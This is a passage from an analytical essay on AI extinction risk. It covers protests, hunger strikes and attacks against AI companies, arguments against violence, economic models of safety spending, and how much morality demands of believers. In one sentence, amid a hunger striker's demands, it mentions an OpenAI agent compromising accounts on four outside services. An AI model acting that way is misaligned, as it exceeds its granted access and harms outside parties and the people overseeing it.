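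Most of the group once shared a house in West Oakland. Reichstadter left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign, and says he is away from them because he wants to guarantee them a future.

Members blocked OpenAI's doors several times between October 2024 and February 2025. On 22 February they chained the front doors shut and sat down in front of them. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain.

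The blockade is unlikely to have delayed any research, because it took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. Kirchner had announced through a bullhorn that the group would try to prevent OpenAI from building its system. Reichstadter later defended the blockades on different grounds, saying that they had won attention around the world. Publicity may be a good reason to blockade an office, but it is hard to call the offence necessary when lawful campaigners can get publicity too.

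The defendants admitted blocking the doors and wanted a trial so that a jury would hear about the threat of extinction. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Police arrested Reichstadter again in December for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

Kaufmyn went to trial first. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness, but in 2026 the jury convicted her on all four misdemeanour charges. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge dismissed one of them, interfering with a business, because of free speech concerns. He sentenced her to 14 days, of which she expected to serve seven. Democracy Now! broadcast her remarks from the county jail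 and said she was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI development. Reichstadter had already spent time in the same jail, so Kaufmyn is more likely the first to serve a sentence for it.

The district attorney said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end". But a juror could have believed everything Russell said about AI and still found that Kaufmyn had trespassed. Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans". Stop AI has since begun demonstrating outside City Hall because, she says, legislators are the ones who need to stop the companies. That brings the group's theory of change, its account of how its actions are supposed to work, closer to that of the lawful campaigners.

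Others have continued to stage disruptive protests. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reports that about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, reports that police arrested four people for blocking the front doors. One was Reichstadter, whom Stop AI says it removed from the group in 2025.

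### The hunger strikes

A hunger striker puts pressure on an opponent without blocking anyone's door. The pressure depends on the opponent caring about the striker or fearing public blame for what happens.

Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices around the start of September 2025 and delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI. His example inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to begin his own outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. The San Francisco Standard interviewed two of the three men by video call two weeks into Reichstadter's strike (*Hunger strikers in SF and London*, 2025).

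Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter. He wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, to say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if the other major companies agreed to do the same. He told Dazed that he had looked for something Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks". By Trazzi's account, a close colleague passed his letter to Hassabis. UnHerd (2026) reports that neither company responded to the protests, and that Reichstadter stopped after 30 days.

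Elliot Callender, who is 22, started another hunger strike outside Anthropic in late November 2026. He wants the company to stop working on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better and each improved version becomes better at making further improvements. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike:

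| Condition | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|
| Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every product | Anthropic |
| Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty | Anthropic |
| Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training | Governments |
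| California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the United States | Governments |
| Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions | Researchers |
| Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition | Callender |
| His health declines past thresholds he has set himself | Nobody by choice |
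| Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours | Nobody by choice |

Anthropic could agree to the warning label without closing its business. Callender wants the label to explain why AIs with very different goals might all seek resources or avoid being shut down, and how long researchers have discussed extinction. The label would also direct users to an incident in which an OpenAI agent compromised accounts on four outside services. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus that AI might end humanity, so Callender is partly asking it to give its customers the same warning.

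Callender's conditions about his health and time let him stop even if nobody concedes anything, which makes the strike safer but weakens it as an ultimatum. He has said that he could continue for 40 days or more, and *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes his view that this would be bad press for Anthropic.

Reports differ on when Callender began his hunger strike. Ferreira and TechSpot wrote of a third day in articles dated 27 November, while Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, counted that date as day five. Pho counted 2 December as day ten, which also makes 23 November day one. That is the best-supported date, because Callender started posting daily updates then. TechSpot was describing an update from his third day, so the lower count may reflect a delay in publishing.

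In the latest report on the strike, dated 2 December, Pho wrote that Callender was still refusing food and that a second protester, Sky Parker, had joined him for a planned four-day fast. Callender intends to take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic adopts the warning.

### How the forums received the strikes

Some readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum admired the 2025 hunger strikers for making a sacrifice in line with their beliefs. Others doubted that the strikes could work. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that the strikes would get attention almost entirely from effective altruists and rationalists who already sympathised, and suspected that they also served to show loyalty to other radicals in AI safety. Another reader was undecided, but thought effective altruists were far too quick to dismiss hunger strikes as useless without good evidence.

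A critic on LessWrong wanted people to work through the consequences carefully before risking their lives, and proposed that the community assume most people who decide to sacrifice themselves have miscalculated, especially when others who share their values disagree. One of the strikers replied that the strike was relatively safe given its length so far, and offered to return to the argument at the end of the year.

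They also argued over whether a hunger strike unfairly makes its target look like a villain for refusing the striker's demands. A defender answered that every protest implies someone is doing wrong. That is true, but a hunger striker also makes the target seem responsible for an injury that the striker could prevent by eating.

The sharpest objection was that attention would reward self-harm. The commenter who doubted that the strikes would reach outsiders also feared that other people would copy them for the same attention, so they downvoted the post and reported it to the moderators. The commenter was partly wrong about reach, since Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge all covered the strikes. There is more evidence for the fear of imitation. Trazzi had followed Reichstadter within two weeks, and when Dazed asked whether more people might risk their bodies or freedom, he said, "That's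 the goal." Hiding such posts might reduce imitation a little, but it would also hide the replies that urge people not to strike.

### Threats and attacks

On 21 November 2025 Kirchner failed to appear in court, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after threats that authorities believed came from him. The next day Stop AI announced that he had assaulted another member, and that it feared he might obtain a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. During an internal dispute, he had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026.

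On 10 April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, and OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Authorities found a manifesto warning of human extinction from AI, according to Fortune (2026). Two days after the attack, police arrested two more people over a shot fired near Altman's home, though it was unclear at the time whether they had targeted him. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that a judge had set a date for Moreno-Gama's preliminary hearing and that new details had emerged about his mental health.

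Safety groups condemned the April attack at once. Stop AI said in a statement carried by Common Dreams that it did not condone "any violence whatsoever". PauseAI wished Altman and his family safety in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). It acknowledged that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they considered ambiguous. He had also joined Stop AI's forum, where he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting there after the group firmly said yes.

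PauseAI argues that peaceful organisations make such attacks less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise wants to give people "something other than violence to do". If the charges are true, access to two nonviolent groups did not stop Moreno-Gama. But nobody has counted how many other people such groups have calmed down, and the number cannot be inferred from one failure.

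### Why believers reject violence

These attacks raise the hardest form of the inconsistency charge. If everyone may die, why do nearly all the people who say so condemn violence against those they think are causing the danger?

Some believe that certain acts are wrong no matter what they would prevent. Yudkowsky refused to lie for the cause even when he thought humanity was nearly certain to die, and most people hold a much stricter rule against killing than against lying. Because an absolute rule can look strange when the alternative is everyone's death, many moral philosophers who accept rules against harming people allow exceptions when the stakes are high enough, and eight billion lives would exceed any threshold they are likely to choose.

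But those exceptions cover only harm that would prevent the catastrophe. Common accounts of when someone may use force to defend others also require that the threat be imminent, that nothing milder would work and that force have a reasonable chance of success. Police who shoot a gunman about to fire can meet these conditions, but someone who attacks the head of one AI company cannot, because that company's staff and the other companies would carry on.

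The spread of the AI industry is itself a reason to reject violence. If CA23 is right about how small Anthropic's lead will be, a competitor would reach the same point within a month even if Anthropic vanished overnight. This argument is factual, so it would not persuade someone who thought that one person or place was indispensable. But to support that belief, they would need to know a great deal about how secretive companies and governments would respond to the loss, and outsiders seldom do.

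Their judgement may be poor in other ways. Suppose violence could help only if the danger is real, lawful efforts will fail, the act would reduce the danger, and the public reaction would not cancel the gain. Someone who is 80% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure of all four. Isolation and fear make overconfidence more likely, and a person's commitments can change quickly. In February 2025 Kirchner was inviting people to join in civil disobedience, and nine months later his own group was warning others about him.

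A critic could reply that comfort distorts judgement just as fear does, and that doing too little may also be a fatal mistake. This is a good argument for re-examining a comfortable life but a weak one for violence, because a killing cannot be undone, while people who have campaigned too timidly can campaign harder later.

### The unilateralist's curse

A large group of believers may not be safe even if each has fairly good judgement. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one member of a group can act alone, the most mistaken member may decide for everyone.

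Suppose 20 people each consider a harmful act, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it justified. The chance that one particular person gets it right is 95%. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all 20 get it right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance that at least one person acts. In general, for *n* people who each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

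| Number of people who could act | Each has a 5% chance of error | Each has a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% |

To keep the whole group's risk down to 5%, each of the 20 people would need an error rate of about a quarter of 1%. Few people are that reliable on a question this hard. It is much easier to adopt a rule that nobody acts on a private conclusion that violence is justified. Even a weaker rule, requiring three of the 20 to reach that conclusion independently before anyone acts, would reduce the risk from 64% to about 7.5%.

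In practice, believers read the same forums and talk to each other, so their errors are not independent. If all 20 always judged alike, the chance that anyone acted would be only 5%, but if they did act, all of them would be wrong and nobody would object. Agreement within a closed group is therefore much less reassuring than agreement among people who think independently.

The rule would also stop a lone person who happened to be right. That drawback is acceptable when a mistake would kill someone, but it is harder to justify for a march or a blog post, where a mistake does little damage. Hunger strikes fall between these cases because the striker bears most of the physical risk. The LessWrong critic proposed a similar norm, that would-be strikers should give weight to the disagreement of people who share their values. The same reasoning applies to AI companies, because if any one of several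 can build superintelligence, the one that most underestimates the danger may build it first.

### Backlash

Violence can also hurt the cause it is meant to serve. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring political violence. When the attack happened, Elmore was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and was asked on landing about a suspect PauseAI said it barely knew. An attack may also make employees less willing to talk to campaigners, and some of the most influential warnings of 2026 came from employees.

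The lasting damage is harder to establish. Five months after the attack, Coxon's resignation brought the extinction warning its largest audience yet, and in October labour unions and civil rights leaders backed a national walkout. The movement evidently recovered from one attack in which nobody was hurt, but that is weak evidence of how it would fare after a murder. Research on how radicals affect support for moderates has mostly covered other movements.

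Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, thinks the warnings are partly to blame. In Goldman's article she argues that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people even when it doesn't call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against lumping together people who want regulation and people who want to destroy technology. He adds that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment.

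Weiss-Blatt's point is a reason for speakers to state probabilities honestly and reject violence clearly, but not a reason to hide a danger they think is real. Doctors still tell patients about serious illnesses, and do so carefully, even though some patients respond badly.

### Private violence and the enforcement of a treaty

Yudkowsky opposes violence by individuals but wants states to be ready to bomb a rogue datacentre. He argues that these positions are consistent because a state enforcing a treaty would be using lawful force. Governments would announce the limits in advance, and a country could avoid attack by keeping to them, whereas the people a lone attacker threatens have no agreed way to comply. A treaty could also bind every competitor, while a lone attack leaves the rest of the industry running. Many people similarly want police to enforce the law but don't want their neighbours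 to do it.

This is consistent, but it does not make an air strike safe or just. The people in the building might be cleaners and technicians, and a country that never signed the treaty could treat the strike as an act of war. If that country had nuclear weapons, enforcing the treaty could itself cause a catastrophe. The number of independent judgements behind the decision also matters more here than its legality. Many governments would have to agree on a treaty's limits and on what counts as a breach, which guards against the unilateralist's curse. A government that bombed a foreign datacentre on its own estimate of the danger would lack this safeguard, and because it has an army, its mistake could kill far more people than any lone attacker could.

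## How much the stakes demand of a society and of a person

Even with violence ruled out, lawful action can demand a little or a lot. A person can sign a petition or give up a career, and a country can fund a few laboratories or tax its whole economy. People who agree about the risk often disagree about how much action it calls for. The question is easier to answer for a country, because governments have long experience deciding how much to spend to prevent deaths.

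### What a country should be willing to pay

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies that figure to AI. He reasons that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 of annual American output per person. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, the payment comes to at least 5% of GDP (the value of everything the country produces) each year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. He places no value on future generations in these estimates.

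But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and money might remove only part of it. Jones's model deals with this. A society has income *y*, which it divides between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. Consumption gives people utility *u*(*c*). At the end of a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as safety spending rises. If people survive, the rest of their lives is worth *V*, which the factor β discounts slightly because it comes later. The society chooses *x* to maximise

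*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*)β*V*.

A society should keep moving money from consumption into safety until what people lose by consuming one dollar less equals the benefit of spending that dollar on safety. That benefit is the reduction in extinction risk the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the future it protects.

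Writing *s* for the share of income that goes to safety, Jones rearranges the condition as

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × (value of remaining life ÷ yearly consumption).

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious guesses for the three terms are 0.01, 1% and 180, which multiply to 1.8%.

For the full calculation he assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone if nobody spends anything, and that unlimited money could remove half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, so, as Jones puts it in his slides, it would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

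| Change to the assumptions | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk starts at 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Society also values one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

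These shares don't fit the arithmetic Jones began with. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and at $10 million a life, a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but takes the spending out of the income of a whole ten-year period, so it counts ten years of sacrifice as one. When both are in the same units, the best amount to spend against a 1% risk is zero on Jones's main assumptions, and the same shares apply to risks ten times as large:

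| Best share of GDP each year, for ten years | Starting risk in Jones's version | Starting risk with all ten years counted |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 15.8% | 1% | 10% |
| 23.2% | 2% | 20% |

By this calculation, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%. The model still supports a very large effort by a society that puts p(doom) at 10%. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that even a 1% risk would justify action on a large economic scale, but the model gives that view much less support.

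The same correction reduces the spending implied by Jones's rule of thumb from 1.8% of GDP a year to 0.18%, or about $56 billion in the United States. The result stays above zero because the rule assumes that the first dollars do more good than they do in the full model. The answer therefore depends heavily on what the first few billion dollars achieve, which nobody has measured. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* puts two question marks beside Jones's figure for effectiveness.

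Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had other doubts. Surveys of AI researchers may give misleading probabilities, because question wording and respondents' biases affect the answers. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI, so the cost of safety is hard to separate from the cost of slower progress. And human extinction may be worse than the sum of everyone's deaths. Accounting for that additional loss would raise the budget, as would planning for the worst plausible probability when nobody knows the true one.

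A stated p(doom) is not enough to set the budget either, because it does not measure how much of the risk people could remove. Someone who thinks AI will kill everyone whatever anyone does should spend nothing on prevention, and so should someone who sees no danger. A p(doom) of 10% could mean that the risk would be 30% if nobody acted, but that people will probably act. It could also mean that the risk is 10% now and would fall to 2% with a serious effort. Only the second reading implies that more money would help.

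Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a dangerous world, and from 25% to 14% in a milder one. Cutting capability research as well lowers it by less than one further percentage point. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, so they show that a large benefit is possible but not that it is likely.

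### What the world spends

Charities' spending on AI safety is growing quickly from a small base. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a grantmaking platform keeps up to date, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and what it expected on 1 November that they would give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $409 million | $1 billion |
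| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

The 2026 total probably overstates spending on extinction risk. Coefficient's billion covers catastrophic risks in general, some money may be counted twice as it passes from one funder to another, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes the effects of AI on young people. By November the foundation had not published a list of the grants it said in June it was finalising.

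AI companies also pay for safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for research and development in one week of July. You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter. Six percent of that total would be about $600 million, but the amount spent on safety must be lower because customers use much of the capacity. However, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures, includes Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. The percentage may therefore understate the staff and attention that safety gets.

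Governments add comparatively little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the United States spent about $20.4 billion of public money on AI contracts and grants of all kinds between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. Most of that money had nothing to do with extinction risk.

Goldman Sachs expects AI-related investment worldwide to reach $1 trillion in 2026, about $540 for every dollar on Manifund's list. The comparison is a little unfair, because datacentres are expensive and alignment research is comparatively cheap, but it shows that the world could easily afford to spend many times more on safety.

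*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, October 2025) used Jones's results to argue that spending should rise by more than three orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a thousandfold. That now looks too strong. One per cent of American GDP is about $310 billion, or roughly 170 times the giving that Manifund expects for 2026, and the corrected rule of thumb implies about 30 times that giving. Even the smallest of these estimates is consistent with Jones's remark to Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

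The gap between what society does and what it ideally would do is large enough that some disputes about the ideal matter less in practice. People who disagree about whether to spend $50 billion or $500 billion, for example, can still agree on what to do next. One LessWrong commenter considered a fairly strict rule, that people should slow AI down only if each year of delay cuts extinction risk by more than one percentage point. The commenter thought that even this rule would justify a delay of about ten years and huge spending on safety, but gave only about a 7% chance that society would come near that level of effort.

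### Money and competence

A government could spend $50 billion a year on safety and waste all of it. MIRI has published a standard that puts more weight on how a project works. Yudkowsky wrote it in November 2017, after an AI researcher asked what a good project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad human-level abilities) would look like. Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, gives each dimension a scale that starts at "token" and passes through "improving" to "adequate", with higher grades on some of them:

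| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The people in charge do not oppose alignment outright | Everyone in command, including the board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Researchers can keep a discovery secret at some cost to themselves | Everyone accepts secrecy, and only people who need a piece of information get it |
| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | A major government could not quietly steal the AI without an unusual effort |
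| Commitment to the common good | Leaders say vague things about sharing the benefits | Leaders commit themselves to humanity's long-term good, and above all to not destroying it |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely see that an AI won't simply do what they want | A technical lead who can invent new safety measures has the power to impose them |
| Resources | The project can attract donors and good researchers | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

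Yudkowsky thought in 2017 that no project deserved a researcher's help, and that failing on one dimension could ruin a project that did well on the others. Merging a careful project with a careless one wouldn't fix this, because the careful team would then be working alongside the careless people.

Today's companies would struggle to meet this standard. If Hubinger and CA23 are right, even Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence and nothing like a two-year lead. The standard also exposes an assumption in Jones's model, that spending always lowers the risk. Yudkowsky feared that a rich person or government persuaded to start a new project would almost certainly create another inadequate competitor. If so, the extra spending would raise the risk.

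Anyone but Yudkowsky would find this test hard to apply. He argued that people without a deep grasp of security cannot recognise it in others, and that a new project with the right mindset "has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", with the possible exception of Paul Christiano. A minister with $50 billion to spend could not check that claim. The emphasis on secrecy also conflicts with a newer idea of good conduct. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to let outside evaluators from several organisations see its internal systems and data. A careful project could keep its secrets and still admit evaluators, but every additional person with access makes theft easier.

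Another way to judge the effort is to compare it with successful ones. A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum contrasts the Apollo programme, whose engineers ran many simulations and planned for unlikely failures, with the world's response to Covid. Its author thinks the response to AI looks much more like the response to Covid, because companies drop safety commitments that become inconvenient, and those with any alignment plan intend to have AI solve the problem for them. Cryptographers, by comparison, typically spend two to five years trying to break a new code before anyone relies on it. Given this record, the author cannot understand how anyone could put the risk of extinction below 25%.

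The comparison supports the complaint about effort better than it supports the number. A careless effort can succeed if the problem is easy, and a person with a p(doom) of 10% may expect it to be easier than the essay's author does. Apollo's engineers also worked with physics they understood and could learn from failed tests, including a fire that killed three astronauts in 1967. Even the Covid response included vaccines that scientists developed within a year. Still, someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction would not normally accept lower standards of care than those for a moon landing.

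The Apollo program cost about $156 billion in 2019 dollars and employed 400,000 people at its peak. Yudkowsky thought in 2021 that an effort of that size would fall well short, and that only one on the scale of the Second World War would start to gain significant time. He later lowered his estimate somewhat, towards the scale of the First World War, because the world's supply of advanced chips depends on a single manufacturer of the machines that print them.

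### One person's share

Suppose 10,000 people, working full time, together cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each cuts it by one ten-thousandth of a point, or one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, each person's work saves about 8,000 lives in expectation.

If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death is worth only $10 to the worker personally. Jones can call his argument selfish because the society that pays to reduce the risk also gets the whole benefit. An individual who acts alone makes the whole sacrifice but gets one eight-billionth of the benefit. The case for personal sacrifice therefore rests almost entirely on concern for others, and someone without that concern would have little reason to leave a good job, however high their p(doom).

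That case has no natural stopping point. A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year contains 80,000 hours, so saving 8,000 expected lives works out to one life for every ten hours of work. Taking a three-hour evening off then means about a third of a life fewer saved, and the same is true of every other evening until the worker breaks down. Exhaustion sets a practical limit, but rest is justified under this calculation only if it leads to more work later.

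It also depends on a number that nobody knows. The one percentage point was an assumption, and other assumptions are just as easy to make:

| What 10,000 people achieve together | Average per person, in expected lives |
|---|---|
| They cut the risk by 1 point | 8,000 saved |
| They cut it by 0.1 points | 800 saved |
| They cut it by 0.001 points | 8 saved |
| They raise it by 0.1 points | 800 lost |

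The last row is a serious possibility, given how many believers accuse each other of making things worse. Suppose someone sees a 55% chance that the whole effort lowers the risk by one point and a 45% chance that it raises the risk by one point. The expected gain is only 0.1 points, or 800 lives each.

An average can also mislead a newcomer, who needs to know what one more person would add. If the total effect grows with the square root of the number of people, the next person adds half the average, or 4,000 lives. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone 90% as good, that falls to about 400.

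Donors face the same uncertainty. Employing 10,000 people for ten years at $200,000 a year each would cost $20 billion. If their work cut the risk by one percentage point, it would save a life in expectation for every $250 spent, whereas the best malaria charities usually need several thousand dollars to save one. If it cut the risk by only 0.05 points, the cost per life would be $5,000, similar to that of those charities.

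p(doom) does not appear anywhere in this calculation. It sets an upper limit, since nobody can remove more than ten points from a 10% risk, but the value of the work depends on how much the risk changes. A person who puts p(doom) at 10% and thinks their work helps has a stronger reason to do it than a person at 90% who thinks nothing will help.

### How much morality can ask

These calculations describe what an action would achieve, but people disagree about whether anyone has a duty to take it. The modern argument began with Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which he wrote while refugees from East Bengal were starving. Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. He pointed out that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if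 it muddies their clothes, and he saw no moral difference between that child and one far away.

If a career in AI safety really would save 8,000 lives in expectation, an accountant who earns $90,000 a year and puts p(doom) at 10% has almost nothing to give up that would be of comparable importance. Singer also offered a weaker version of his principle, in which people need not sacrifice anything morally significant. Under that version, the accountant could protect their health and their children's education but would still have to give up most of their luxuries.

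The rescuer at the pond can see the child and knows that wading in will work, while the accountant would almost certainly make no difference to AI risk. This doesn't remove the accountant's duty altogether, because people have duties about risks too. A driver should repair faulty brakes even if they would probably never cause a crash. But the driver has good evidence about brakes, while the accountant can only guess how much one more person would help AI safety.

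Many philosophers reply with the demandingness objection, which holds that a moral theory must be wrong if it asks for nearly everything. David Sobel pointed out in 2007 that this objection counts the burden a theory places on the people who must help but ignores the burden on the people who go without help. If AI kills everyone, a morality that let the accountant do nothing will have placed a very heavy burden on the victims.

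In 1982, Samuel Scheffler proposed a compromise that lets people give their own interests extra weight, so that they need not make a sacrifice unless the benefit to others is, say, a hundred times as large. This works well for ordinary charity but fails to protect the accountant. Even if they count their own life as a thousand lives, that is still fewer than 8,000. Limiting what such large stakes can demand requires a ceiling on the total sacrifice, and any particular ceiling will look somewhat arbitrary. The pledge to give away 10% of income, popular among effective altruists, is one such ceiling and would cost the accountant $9,000 a year.

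J. O. Urmson argued in 1958 that some acts are good but go beyond duty. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades is a hero, but nobody would have blamed him for not doing it. On this view, the accountant could keep their job and give a modest amount without doing anything wrong, though they would deserve admiration if they quit to work on AI risk. The charge that calm believers are failing morally is then much weaker, because critics would be blaming them for not being heroes.

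But Joe Horton argued in 2017 that optional sacrifices still come with obligations. If you can rescue two children from a collapsing building, and you would suffer the same terrible injury whether you saved one or both, you may refuse to go in. If you do go in, though, it would be wrong to save only one. Likewise, the accountant may decline to give anything, but if they are going to give $9,000 anyway, they should not choose a project they know to be much less useful than another. People who have already made the sacrifice of changing careers for AI safety also have less excuse for picking the most pleasant research topic.

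### When most people do nothing

Singer's principle is so demanding partly because other people ignore it. If everyone in rich countries gave a little to the poor, no one would have to give a lot. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argued that other people's failure to help should not require a person to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part.

As a rough guide, the optimal spending in the corrected version of Jones's model at a p(doom) of 10% is 15.8% of a society's income for ten years. If everyone paid the same proportion, the accountant's share would be about $14,000 a year, more than the 10% pledge. If 1% of GDP were enough, it would be $900 a year. A fair share can be quite large when the danger is large, and someone who only posts about extinction would fall short of either figure.

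Suppose two children are drowning and two adults are standing by the pond. One adult walks away and the other saves one child. On Murphy's view, the adult who helped has done a fair share and need not save the second child, but most people think that adult should. The problem is worse for AI risk. In Jones's model the first dollars do the most good, so the accountant's money achieves most when nobody else is giving. Under Murphy's principle, the accountant still owes no more than if everyone gave.

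Fair shares also apply only to duties to help. A person who works on making AI more capable may be adding to the danger, and most people think we have much stricter duties not to harm others than to rescue them. An engineer on a pretraining team couldn't fulfill the duty not to harm by donating $14,000 a year, just as a factory owner couldn't justify poisoning a river by giving to a hospital.

### Future people and tiny probabilities

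So far the accountant has counted only people alive today. Suppose that humanity, if it avoids extinction, would survive for a million years with 8 billion people alive at a time, each living 80 years. That is about 100 trillion future lives, and a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk would save 100 million of them in expectation.

Andreas Mogensen took up this kind of reasoning in *Moral Demands and the Far Future*. Philosophers usually assume that utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, requires rich people to give their money to the poor. Mogensen argued that it seems to require them to improve the long-term future instead, and that this would override even the duty to relieve extreme poverty. This changes the demandingness problem, because ending poverty would take a limited amount of money, so each person's burden would be small if everyone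 helped. But people can always do a little more to protect a future of 100 trillion lives, so the burden could stay heavy even if everyone helped. Murphy's principle would then do much less to lighten the accountant's burden.

The accountant could reject the premise. Some philosophers deny that failing to bring future people into existence wrongs anyone, and on that view the 8,000 present lives are the right number. Others accept that future people matter but distrust any argument that multiplies an enormous value by a minute probability. In the standard example, Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. However unlikely the promise, the stranger can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

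One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon did for those below one in 10,000. Under that rule the accountant can ignore a one-in-a-million effect, but so can the other 9,999 people, and together they would ignore an effect of a full percentage point. One in a million is also about the risk of dying during a few hours of driving, and people sensibly wear seatbelts on much shorter trips.

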